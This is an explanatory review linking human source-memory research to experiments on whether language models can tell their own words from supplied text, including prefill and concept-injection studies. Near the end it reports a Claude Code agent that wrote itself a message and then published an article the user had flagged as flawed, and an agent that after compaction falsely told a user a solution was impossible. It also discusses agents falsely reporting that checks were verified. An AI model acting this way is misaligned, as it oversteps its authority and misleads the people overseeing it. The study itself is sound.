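Brain imaging has not settled whether people read a label or weigh cues when they judge whether information came from themselves or from outside. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) pooled nine studies with 172 healthy people. At a lenient statistical threshold, this judgment involved parts of the cerebellum and the right anterior medial prefrontal cortex, among other areas. Few regions survived correction for the number of comparisons, probably because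 there were so few studies. Even a firm result would show where in the brain people make the judgment, but not how they make it.

A person who gets the source of a memory wrong may have stored good information about it and failed to retrieve it, so the claim that memories carry no label is also easy to overstate. Standard tests present each item without anything that recalls its source, so they can't distinguish well between failing to store the source and failing to retrieve it. *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (Symeonidou and Kuhlmann, 2021) addresses this with a test that makes stored source information easier to retrieve.

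A more serious worry is that the framework can explain almost any result. Before their experiment, Garrison and colleagues considered whether speaking words aloud would help or hurt people's later source judgments. If it hurt, the explanation would be that speaking made the two sources more alike, and if it helped, that speaking made them more different. The framework is more useful when it predicts the direction of an effect in advance, as it did for another part of the same study.

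### The standard experiment and its score

That study had 45 participants and 288 familiar word pairs, such as "bacon and eggs". For each pair, participants either saw or heard both words, or were given only the first and had to supply the second. They then said the completed pair aloud or silently. After each set of 24 pairs, they took a test with 36 first words, 12 of them new. For each word, they answered whether its partner had been "perceived", "imagined" or "new". Researchers have since given a test of this kind to language models.

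The score separates knowing that an item is old from knowing where it came from. Imagine that one participant gives these answers, with 12 items of each kind:

| Item | Answered "perceived" | Answered "imagined" | Answered "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Imagined | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| New | 2 | 0 | 10 |

This participant recognized 21 of the 24 old items, meaning they answered either "perceived" or "imagined" for each. They gave the right source for 17 of those 21 (9 perceived and 8 imagined), so their source score is 17/21, or 81%. The three forgotten items don't affect this score. The separate recognition score is the share of old items recognized minus the share of new items wrongly called old, which is 21/24 − 2/12, or about 71%.

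A source score can hide a bias toward one answer. Someone who answered "perceived" to every item they recognized would score 100% on perceived items and 0% on imagined ones, or close to 50% overall, without telling the sources apart. Researchers therefore also look at the direction of errors. In the example, three of the participant's four errors on imagined items (75%) were "perceived" answers, while only one of the three errors on perceived items (33%) was an "imagined" answer. Garrison and colleagues found the same bias. People mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse, whether they had listened or read, and whether they had spoken or stayed silent.

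One possible cause is that people assume they would remember the effort of coming up with a word, so when they remember no effort, they conclude that the word came from outside. The assumption is reasonable, but it fails when the effort was slight or the memory of it has faded.

Inner speech is more like heard speech than like print, so one prediction was that people would have more trouble telling where words came from after listening than after reading. They did, but only for words they had supplied themselves. They recognized these words slightly better than words they had heard, so they remembered the words but lacked a good cue to their source.

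Speaking aloud helped participants tell the words they had produced themselves from the words they had heard. They spoke both kinds, so remembering that they had said a word could not have told them where it came from. Garrison and colleagues suggest that planning to say a word one has just produced takes more mental work than repeating one just heard, and leaves a more distinctive memory trace.

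### Imagining an action until it seems done

Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, tested memory for simple actions such as breaking a toothpick, which are closer to locking a door than word pairs are. In the first session of each of their two experiments, people heard descriptions of actions. They performed some, imagined performing others, and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing various actions, some of them new, one, three or five times each. Finally, they said which actions had occurred in the first session, and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

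The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to wrongly claim that they had performed it in the first. This happened with actions they had only heard about, and even with actions that had not come up in the first session. Psychologists call the effect imagination inflation.

*Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes an older version of the experiment, in which people rate how likely it is that each of 40 events happened to them in childhood, later imagine a few of the unlikely ones, and then rate the list again. Their confidence that the imagined events happened tends to rise. But the experimenter doesn't know which events happened, so imagining one might sometimes revive a true memory. Very low ratings also tend to rise the second time, whatever people do in between. Goff and Roediger avoided the first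 problem because they knew which actions each person had performed.

In *Effective Cue Utilization Reduces Memory Errors in Older Adults*, Thomas and Bulevich (2006) used odd actions, such as kissing a toy frog, that participants were unlikely to perform at home between sessions. When participants imagined kissing the frog, they were told to picture its color and how it felt against their lips. People normally take such details as signs that an event really happened, so the instructions gave imagined actions some of the same signs as real ones.

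Thomas and Bulevich note that in earlier studies, extra imagining also made people more likely to say "I did it" about actions they had performed. So at least part of the effect seems to be a general readiness to answer "did", which raises correct and false claims together. Counting only the false claims would not reveal this. Similarly, an agent that reports "verified" more often will do so both for checks it made and for checks it didn't, so its correct and false reports will both increase.

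People can falsely remember doing something after imagining it only once. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* (Seamon, Philbin and Harrison, 2006), people walked around a campus and performed or imagined familiar and bizarre actions at various stops. Two weeks later, they falsely remembered performing some of the actions they had imagined once, even when they had imagined the experimenter doing them.

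There are two main explanations for why people mistake imagined actions for real ones. Imagining an action may add sensory detail, so that the memory resembles one of a real action, or it may just make the action familiar, which people take as a sign that they did it. Dudek and Polczyk describe an earlier study that tried to counter both effects. One group imagined events from a viewpoint unlike that of most old memories, which should make the imagined versions easier to spot. Another group first answered a separate questionnaire about the same events, which gave them another reason to find the events familiar. The two measures worked only when combined, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

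Imagining can also reduce some memory errors. People who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block often remember reading that he broke it. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021) found that people made this error less often when they imagined the sentence while reading it. Forming an image seems to help people remember what a sentence said. It causes errors when they are later asked whether the imagined event happened.

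Thomas and Bulevich compared 54 people whose average age was in the seventies with 54 people in their twenties. Older people make more source errors, either because they store fewer details or because they use the stored details poorly. To separate these explanations, the researchers varied the delay before the test and, in a second experiment, told people at the test how to use details of a memory to judge its source. They concluded that older adults store useful details but have difficulty retrieving and using them, which makes those details a human counterpart of an idle signal.

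### False admissions and false denials

Agents both generate the content of their false reports and state it, so it matters whether saying something changes later memory of it. In *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, Bücken, Otgaar and colleagues (2022) tested this with 30 students and 24 small actions, such as crossing one's arms. Each student performed eight actions, imagined eight, and did nothing with the other eight. The students then sorted cards for all 24 actions into piles for "performed", "imagined" and "nothing".

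Next, the students made a statement about each performed or imagined action ten times in a row, trying to sound convincing. Most statements were true, but each student lied about two actions, denying one that they had performed and claiming to have performed one that they had only imagined. Then the students sorted the cards again, with instructions to go by what they had done in the first task.

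After the false admission, 16 of the 30 students (53%) moved the imagined action to the "performed" pile. Four moved it from "imagined" to "nothing", and one moved it from "nothing" to "performed". After the false denial, nobody moved the performed action to "imagined", and one student moved it to "nothing".

Bücken and colleagues point out that they can't fully separate the effect of admitting an action from that of having imagined it, because nobody falsely admitted to an action from the "nothing" group. Their other figures help separate the two a little. Accuracy on the eight imagined actions fell from 75% to 67% between the two sorts, a loss of about two-thirds of an action per student. The 20 students who moved the falsely admitted action out of the "imagined" pile alone account for a loss of that size. The other seven imagined actions, which students had truthfully denied performing,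 therefore show almost no net change. Imagining an action earlier in the session was evidently not enough to create a memory of doing it. Admission may still work partly by making people imagine the action again while they talk about it.

The contrast between admissions and denials is probably partly because people remember their own actions well. At the first sort, students were right about 95% of performed actions. Performing an action leaves memories of movement as well as sight, and denying it ten times may have reminded students that they did it. The test came within the same half hour, so we can't tell from this study what denial does over weeks.

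People can also mistake their own actions for someone else's. In *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* (Lange, Hollins and Bach, 2017), people took turns with a partner making shapes with their bodies. Each made 45 shapes and watched 45. The next day, 18 people tried to reproduce their own shapes, and produced on average 23.8 of them plus 8.3 of their partner's. Another 17 tried to reproduce their partner's shapes, and produced on average 15.9 of those plus 7.7 of their own. Some of these errors could be guesses that happened to match a shape from the wrong set, since there are few ways to make an A with one's arms. But people clearly made mistakes in both directions. The shapes were numerous and similar, and people recalled them a day later, whereas Bücken's students had a few distinct gestures and no delay. People seem to remember reliably what they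 did only when the cues are good.

### Checking the stove again

Van den Hout and Kindt found in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003) that checking something repeatedly, such as whether a door is locked, can make doubt about it worse. They wanted to explain why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who check things over and over still don't trust their memory of having checked. Their participants were healthy people using an animated gas stove on a computer.

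In the first two experiments, with 39 and 40 participants, everyone checked the stove once at the start and once at the end, and answered questions about their memory each time. In between, one group kept checking the stove and the other kept checking virtual light bulbs. The stove group's memory stayed accurate, but their recollections became much less vivid and detailed, and they lost confidence in them. The light bulb group showed no such change. The first test might have warned the light bulb group to pay attention for the second, so a third experiment, with 20 people in each group, left out the first test. The stove group again had vaguer recollections and less confidence than the light bulb group.

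Van den Hout and Kindt think that familiarity is responsible. After many checks, a person processes the stove by its meaning ("off, as usual") and takes in less of how it looks, so the last check leaves a memory with little detail. In the source-monitoring framework, such detail usually marks a memory as real, so people who lack it doubt a check they did make.

The loss of confidence in memory after repeated checking is well established. *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust* (Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault, 2006) found this loss with real objects. *OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2019) pooled 28 experiments with 1,662 participants and found large drops in memory confidence, vividness and detail.

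Feeling unsure is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has checked. In the stove experiments, the people who had checked most were the least sure of what they had seen. Doubting their memory does not obviously make people easier to mislead either. Dudek and Polczyk expected people who distrust their memory to be more open to imagination inflation, but found no relation among 279 participants, whether the distrust was a lasting trait or induced by the experimenters.

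### Remembering and knowing

In 1985, the psychologist Endel Tulving introduced a way to ask about such differences. When people recognize an item, they also say whether they "remember" it or "know" it. They "remember" it if they recall something about the occasion, such as what they thought when the item appeared. They "know" it if they are sure it occurred but don't recall the occasion. The word "know" is a little misleading, because it describes an experience and the person may be wrong.

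The person on the train may remember turning the key, or may just know that the door is locked. *Phenomenological validity of an OCD-memory model and the remember/know distinction* (2003), a companion to the stove experiments, uses this distinction to describe what repeated checking does. The person can still answer correctly about the stove but recalls little of the last check, as is typical of "know" judgments. People who check again to regain the feeling of remembering tend to lose more of it.

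People can say they "remember" something that never happened, as Roediger and McDermott (1995) showed in *Creating False Memories*. Their participants studied lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that left out an obvious associate, "sleep". Participants later recalled the missing word 40% of the time. In experiments of this type, about half of people say they remember hearing it.

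False memories can also be rich in detail. *Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) mentions a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder as small, black, in a case and without a visible antenna. Detail is a useful cue because real events usually leave more of it, but it also makes a false memory seem more real.

Both judgments concern past events, which sets them apart from the feeling of knowing, a judgment about whether one has an answer at all.

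### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People don't remember where they learned much of what they believe. Most people can name the capital of Australia, for example, but have no idea where they learned it. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. If a belief needs support, and the believer has forgotten that support, it is hard to say why keeping the belief is reasonable.

Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people don't keep track of their grounds for each belief, and could hardly be expected to, since the records would clutter a limited memory. He therefore rejected the view that people should keep such records and drop a belief when they lose its grounds, because anyone who followed that rule would have to give up most of what they believe. He concluded that a person may keep a belief unless they have positive reason to think that its grounds were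 bad.

Harman gives the example of Karen, a student who changes her mind about her talents after seeing the results of an aptitude test. Days later she learns that the results were someone else's. If she remembers that her new beliefs are based on the test, she should give them up. If she has forgotten this, Harman's rule allows her to keep them, even though the test was her only evidence for them.

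Many people find that result too generous, because a guess seems to become justified merely because the person forgot it was a guess. Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999) suggests a way to resist it. His character Sally believes that broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified if she read it in the science section of a good newspaper, but not if she read it in a tabloid she had no reason to trust, even though things may seem exactly the same to her now. On his view, the justification depends on how she formed the belief. Critics answer that it is strange to fault someone for a difference they can no longer detect.

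Whether a claim has been verified depends on what happened before the speaker made it, not on what the speaker can now recall. Goldman thinks justification works the same way. The dispute about blame is separate. Harman's defense of people rests partly on how hard it is for them to keep records, which software can do easily. An agent with access to a log of its tool calls therefore has less excuse than Karen for losing track of where a belief came from.

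### Whether monitoring makes memory reliable

In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian accepts that people construct the scenes they remember from stored experience, things others told them, general knowledge and imagination. Memory is still fairly reliable, partly, he argues, because people monitor what they construct. They judge whether a piece of information came from experience and whether they are remembering or merely imagining, and they tend to accept only what passes these checks.

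Even a fairly lax filter can halve the error rate among the recollections a person accepts. Suppose that memory produces 100 candidate recollections, of which 80 are accurate, and the person accepts 90% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones. They then accept 72 accurate recollections and 8 inaccurate ones, so 90% of what they accept is right, up from 80% without the filter.

The same filter gives worse results when fewer of the candidates are accurate. If only 50 of the 100 are accurate, the person accepts 45 accurate and 20 inaccurate ones, so 69% of what they accept is right. Monitoring improves on the raw output in both cases, but it can't make memory reliable unless the process that produces the candidates is already fairly good. Michaelian's account therefore needs both a good process and good monitoring, and laboratory evidence that people can judge sources supports only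 the monitoring.

The experiments on false memory raise a harder objection. A filter helps only if it rejects inaccurate memories more often than accurate ones, and imagining the frog's color and feel gives a false memory the same qualities that the filter uses as signs of accuracy. A defender of Michaelian can reply that psychologists design these procedures to fool people, and that such errors are rare in ordinary life. This is plausible for unusual actions like kissing a frog, but less so for routine ones like locking a door, because people often picture a routine action just before they would normally perform it.

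Monitoring also judges where a memory came from, which is separate from whether it is true. People can be right about a detail a friend told them and wrong about one they saw in bad light. Michaelian argues that blending accurate testimony into a memory can leave it as accurate as before, or more so. But the person may then be right about the event and wrong about having witnessed it. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* treats mistakes about the source as harmful in themselves, because people who take an imagined event for a real one don't know what they experienced and go on to treat their imagining as evidence. Similarly, if a user asks an agent whether it ran the tests, an agent that mistakenly believes it did will give a wrong answer even if the code works.

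The account also fits some memories better than others. When people recall an episode, they can monitor details such as its sights and surroundings, but Sally's belief about broccoli comes with no such details. She may have judged the newspaper's reliability when she read it, and that judgment could explain why the belief is likely to be true. But she cannot now use the cues that Johnson and Raye described to tell whether she ever looked into the matter or just picked the belief up somewhere.

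## A human source-memory test given to six language models

A word-pair test like the one Garrison and colleagues gave to people needs few changes to work on a language model. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted one for six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The test measures whether a model can tell a word it made up from a word in its prompt. An agent would need the same ability to separate its guesses from its tool results, but the test does not measure whether a model can tell what has been verified.

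### One trial, three arrangements

Suppose the first word of a pair is "bed". On a supplied trial, the prompt also contains the second word, say "rest", and the model must report it exactly. On a self-generated trial, the prompt has a blank instead, which the model must fill with a single English word it has not used before. The model then rates how related the two words are, from 0 to 100. Finally, it labels the second word "external" (the prompt provided it) or "internal" (the model imagined it) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

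The researchers arranged these steps in three ways. In the first, the model gives all four answers in a single reply, and every trial starts with an empty context. In the second, it answers the four questions in successive turns of a growing conversation. In the third, a delayed test, the model first works through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them with the second word supplied, and gives only the second word and the relatedness rating for each. Then it sees only the first word of each pair and has to say where the second word came from.

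In the first two arrangements, the blank or the supplied word is a few lines above the question. A short program could answer by checking whether the slot was empty, so a perfect score would not require anything like source memory. This shortcut still works after the delay, although Ranjan and colleagues describe the delay as removing it. The earlier turns stay in the same conversation, so the program could search for "bed" and check the slot beside it. Unlike a person, who may have lost the information, a model that fails the delayed test has not found or not used text that is still in its context. An agent that writes its report at the end of a long task is in much the same position, since its test output may be many pages up.

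### When the answer is close by

The first experiment ran 3,456 trials across the two arrangements without a delay. All six models identified all of their own words, but their results on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of supplied words right when it answered everything in one reply and 100% over several turns, while the smallest Gemma model got 47.9% over several turns.

Many of the errors began before a model was asked about the source. In the single-reply arrangement, the smallest Gemma wrote a different word from the one supplied on 63.2% of supplied trials. If the prompt supplies "rest" and the model writes "pillow", the answer "internal" is scored as wrong, although it fairly describes the source of "pillow". On the 53 trials where this model copied the word, it always named the source correctly.

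Spreading the questions over several turns cut the model's copying errors to 10.4%, but it named the right source for only 53.5% of the words it copied correctly. It still labeled all of its own words "internal", so it must have given many supplied words that label too. A model that always answered "internal" would also score 100% on self-generated words, so the perfect scores are weaker evidence of source memory than they seem.

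### Discrimination and bias after a delay

The delayed test covered 4,800 simulated conversations and 72,000 source judgments. In half of the conversations, the models received feedback after each answer. Since half of the words were supplied, the average accuracy and the share of "external" answers can be calculated from the two accuracy figures.

| Delayed test | Supplied words right | Self-generated words right | Average | "External" answers |
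|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% | 59.4% |
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 68.9% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 49.9% |

The advantage for self-generated words has turned into a disadvantage. One might conclude that models remember what they read better than what they wrote, but a preference for the answer "external" would also raise the first column and lower the second. Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. Let $H$ be the share of self-generated words that a model calls "internal", and $F$ the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls "internal". Then

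$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, $d'$, is discrimination, and 0 means that the answers carry no information about the source. The second, $c$, is bias, and here a positive value means reluctance to say "internal". A model that says "external" 80% of the time whatever the item is has $H = F = 0.2$. It gets 80% of the supplied words right, but its $d'$ is 0 and its $c$ is 0.84.

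Putting the averages without feedback into these formulas gives $d' \approx 0.42$ and $c \approx 0.51$, which is weak discrimination and a clear bias toward "external". These pooled figures are rough because they mix very different models. Ranjan and colleagues calculated $d'$ for each conversation and averaged within each model. Without feedback, most models were close to 0, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 after ten pairs and 1.62 after twenty. Its ten-pair score was fairly high, since their correction for perfect scores caps $d'$ at about 2.8 for ten pairs.

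The 27-billion-parameter Gemma, in a version trained to run at lower numerical precision, was at the other extreme. In 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, it called every one of its own words "external", and in the other 24 it called every one "internal". A model with even patchy information about individual words would probably have varied its answers more within a conversation.

Both sources were equally frequent, so a fixed preference for one would give 50% accuracy overall. The supplementary material suggests that a model with a $d'$ near 0 can still be more accurate than chance because it favors the more frequent source, but that can't be the reason here. The preference can, however, explain the high score on supplied words alone.

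Copying errors do not explain the poor results either. Even when a model had copied the supplied word correctly, it named the right source only 79.1% of the time without feedback and 53.4% with it.

### What feedback changed

With feedback, each new item came with a message about the previous one. While the models worked through the pairs, the message described a supplied trial as "a perceived trial type", leaving written labels in the conversation that the models could use later. During the test, the message gave the correct source of the previous word. Even so, average accuracy was no higher with feedback (56.6%) than without it (57.4%).

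The averages with feedback give a $d'$ of about 0.33 and a $c$ of almost exactly 0, so the bias toward "external" disappeared while discrimination stayed about as weak as before. Ranjan and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as evidence that feedback improved the attribution of self-generated words rather than merely shifting the criterion, but a shifted criterion seems to fit the combined results of the six models better.

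Individual models went in opposite directions, though. Llama 3.3 improved to a $d'$ of 2.28 after ten pairs. The smallest Gemma fell to -0.95, meaning that it called its own words "external" more often than it called supplied words "external". *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a simple bias can't produce a negative value because it moves the answers to all items alike. Discrimination below chance therefore means that the evidence behind the answers is in reverse order. On this reading, the small Gemma had some information about each word's source but attached it to the wrong label.

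Much of the reversal could instead come from following the feedback too literally, without any memory of the words. In a randomly ordered list with five words of each kind, an "internal" item makes it slightly more likely that the next one is "external", so a model that repeats the source named in the last message will be right about four times in nine. A model that answers with whichever source the messages have named more often so far will be right only about 35% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of roughly -0.8.

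### Confidence

In the first experiment, models were more confident when they were right and less confident after a copying error. In the delayed test, this link almost disappeared. Among the 4,519 conversations that contained both right and wrong answers, average confidence on the six-point scale was 0.001 points higher for right answers. It was 0.06 points higher for right answers without feedback and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering, with the odds of a higher rating differing about 40-fold between the least and most confident models.

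An overall difference of zero can mask differences between the two kinds of words. Confidence tracked correctness much better for supplied words than for self-generated ones. This could happen if a model were more confident whenever it answered "external". Its confident answers would then be right for supplied words and wrong for its own, and the two effects would cancel. Its confidence would reflect the answer it gave rather than the memory behind it.

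With feedback and ten pairs, Llama 3.3 discriminated best, but its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.34, worse than guessing. The low figure comes from pooling supplied and self-generated words, for which the model's typical confidence differed. For supplied words alone, its confidence tracked correctness better with feedback than without.

### The human comparison

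The word pairs came from an earlier experiment on people, which Ranjan and colleagues use as a baseline. People score well above chance on tests of this kind, but far from perfectly. Participants in the baseline study mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Their confidence predicted their accuracy best for perceived words. For imagined words, they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

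The models resemble people in their errors and confidence, but most of them lack people's ability to tell the sources apart. The comparison is only qualitative, because the human studies differ in design and number of trials. A similar bias also need not have a similar cause. People may call a word "perceived" because they remember no effort in producing it. It is unclear why models prefer "external", but the order of the options does not explain it, because the researchers alternated which one came first.

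The models could also have used the relatedness of the words in a pair, a kind of cue people use. They rated pairs they had completed themselves 12.8 points more related than supplied pairs, presumably because they filled the blank with a strong associate. A model that recovered the pair could have used this difference to guess its source without looking at the slot. Most of the models evidently made little use of either relatedness or the slot.

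Feedback seems to help people more than it helps the models. *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2024) found that, compared with feedback about speed, feedback about accuracy improved people's identification of imagined memories and their metacognitive judgments about them. With feedback, the models also became more accurate on their own words but lost about as much accuracy on supplied words. Since the human gain concerns imagined memories, some of it could also be a shift in bias towards answering "imagined".

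### How far the result reaches

The models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the format may have limited them further. In the delayed test, they had to reply with two fields, a judgment and then a confidence, so they could not write out a search for the pair before answering. A current reasoning model could write out that search, and the task might be trivial for it. That ability would be useful in an agent, but it would show only that the model can consult its record.

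The models may also not have seen all of every conversation. The researchers ran them in Ollama, a program for running open models locally, and left the context length at its default. Ollama's *Context length* lists defaults of about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory. The longest conversations with feedback might not have fit within the smallest of these. The context limit probably isn't the main cause of the failures, because most models were already near chance after ten short pairs without feedback, and doubling the list made little difference.

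Llama 4 has more parameters in total than Llama 3.3 but did much worse without feedback. Ranjan and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 4 has fewer parameters active at any one time. With only two models to compare, this effect can't be separated from other differences in how Meta built and trained them.

The study also measured only behavior, so it can't show whether a model with a $d'$ near 0 lacks information about where a word came from or has that information but doesn't use it.

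### Tests with stronger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the delayed word-pair test with stronger models, but there are several related studies. In the closest, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a short text in a conversation as the model's own message, the user's or the system's, and asked 25 open models who had written it. Only seven attributed the text to themselves clearly more often when it was in their own message. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, attributed the text to itself with a probability of 0.77 when it was in its own message and at most 0.07 when it was in the user's or the system's. Success was only partly related to total size and unrelated to scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so stronger models will not necessarily do better.

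This test has no delay, and the model need not have produced the text, so a model can succeed by reading the label on the message. Formatting can also affect the answer. The template normally adds an empty reasoning section to Qwen's own earlier messages. When Qwen had to answer without reasoning, leaving out this section lowered its probability of claiming its message from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, it still claimed 63% of its messages when the section was left out.

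Frontier models can have a strong bias too. In pilot work, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. The models had to rely on style, because no conversation labels showed the source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but with any of five prompts they labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 could still distinguish the two kinds of message fairly well, even though it nearly always answered "human". Its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Raw accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of what a model can tell apart.

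Models that read images allow a test closer to the original meaning of reality monitoring. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations while the model answered questions about an image. Of six models, only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified the added concept as a thought, in about 35% of trials. When the image was blank gray, this model reported seeing the concept in 0% of trials at first, rising to 51% as the researchers strengthened the pattern. People make a similar mistake after imagining something vividly.

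Deployed agents can confuse sources even when the conversation is in their context. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the developer Gareth Dwyer describes asking Claude to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed them, wrote itself a message saying that the errors were intentional and that it should deploy the article, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "no that was your message!" In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), he argues that such confusion is a separate fault from hallucination. This is reasonable because the message existed and Claude was wrong only about who had written it. This is one user's account, so it doesn't show how often such confusion happens.

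An agent can also lose the record. When a long session fills the context window, the harness replaces the older part with something shorter, a step called compaction. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a session in which Qwen3.8-27B had settled on a solution before compaction. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original solution was impossible. The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its solution in all 15 runs. They also compared three methods of compaction, and the agent kept to its solution about twice as often with the one that preserved all of its visible messages word for word as with the other two. Woolford and Suzuki add that compaction can also change an agent's confidence in its earlier claims, and can leave it falsely confident.

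## How models recognize words they did not intend to say

Behavioral tests of source memory do not show whether a model identifies a word's source by rereading the conversation or by using some internal record of having produced the word. Experiments with prefills address this more directly. A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from it as if the words were its own. Researchers can insert words this way, ask the model whether it meant to say them, and alter its internal states to find out what the answer depends on.

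### An unlikely word in Claude's reply

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran such an experiment on several of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks it to say immediately what word it thinks of. Lindsey then fills in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually apologizes or calls the word an accident, which is correct.

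To disown "bread", the model has to estimate how likely it was to say "bread". It could reread the text and work out what it would have said, or it could use what it computed before the word appeared, which Lindsey calls its prior intention. The second method is possible because attention gives later tokens access to earlier activations. Information flows only forward, so the activations on the sentence are the same whatever word follows. They could therefore contain a prediction of the reply that the prefill has not affected.

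Lindsey tested whether Claude's answer depends on these earlier activations by using concept injection, which means adding the internal pattern for a word to a model's activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations as the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of the same recording for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad h' = h + s \, v_{\text{bread}}$$

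Here $h$ is the activation vector at one layer for one token of the sentence, $h'$ is the vector that replaces it, and $s$ is the injection strength, from 1 to 16. The text of the conversation stays the same.

Adding the "bread" pattern to the sentence made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to accept the prefilled word as intentional. Claude also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, the reason was so strange that Claude then backed away from it. This is a little like imagination inflation, because an idea planted by someone else leads to a false report of one's own past behavior.

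Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and added several controls. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for a different word to test whether any disturbance makes Claude more agreeable. The matching pattern reduced apologies more than this control did, so the content of the pattern matters. In another, Lindsey injected the "bread" pattern after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the question about whether Claude had meant it, and found no similar drop in apologies. The pattern therefore has to be present before the word, which rules out the possibility that Claude accepts "bread" merely because the idea of bread is active when it answers.

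Lindsey plots the apology rates without stating percentages. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 show the largest drops, and many of the other models show smaller ones. Each model's figure is its best result across all layers and strengths. This tends to exaggerate small effects, because some settings will do well by chance. It is less of a concern for Opus 4.1, whose drop is concentrated in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the model.

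In a separate test, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The 20% figure often comes up in discussions of this work, but it does not measure how often models recognize words they did not intend to say. In Opus 4.1, injection worked best for this test at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where it had no effect on the apologies, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

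The prefill experiment shows that Claude's answer depends on activations from before the word appeared. It is less certain whether those activations hold an intention. Injecting "bread" also makes Claude more likely to answer "bread" when it is free to choose. Claude could therefore arrive at "bread" without having stored an intention, by later using the altered activations to work out what it would have said. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between the raw text and a finished prediction, and the model could be using anything along it. The experiment rules out a model that relies only on the text. Claude could still copy out the sentence accurately during injection, so the words remained available to it.

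### Haggis and the user's request

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar comparison in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the user's question, examine its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

The experiment uses pairs of requests with the same number of tokens. One pair is "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". If the user lets Llama pick the food but the researchers start the reply with "Haggis is", Llama tends to report a prefill. If it chooses its own food, it correctly reports none.

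G. and Lindsey then used a form of activation patching to change the information about the request that was available to the model. As it generates text, a model caches keys and values for every earlier token. At each layer, the keys determine how strongly a later token attends to an earlier one, and the values are the information the later token receives. The researchers replaced the cached keys and values for the user's tokens with those from the other request.

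| | Creating a false report | Removing a correct report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Think of a food | Think of a food |
| Start of the reply | The model's own choice | "Haggis is", added by researchers |
| Verdict without the swap | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| Entries swapped in from | Describe haggis | Describe haggis |
| Verdict after the swap | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The swap created a false report in all eight subjects tested, including food, sports, philosophers and inventions. The researchers had to choose when to make the swap, however, because making it at the first generated token worked in only five of the eight. They also tested whether the swap could suppress correct reports, using the five subjects in which short prefills reliably triggered detection. The swap lowered the probability of "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects, including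 food, and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

The swap also works if the researchers make it after the model has finished its answer, just before the model examines it. By then the model has already computed the activations for the answer, and the swap doesn't change them. The verdict therefore can't depend only on something the model computed while reading "Haggis is". The model has to compare the answer with the request when it gives its verdict.

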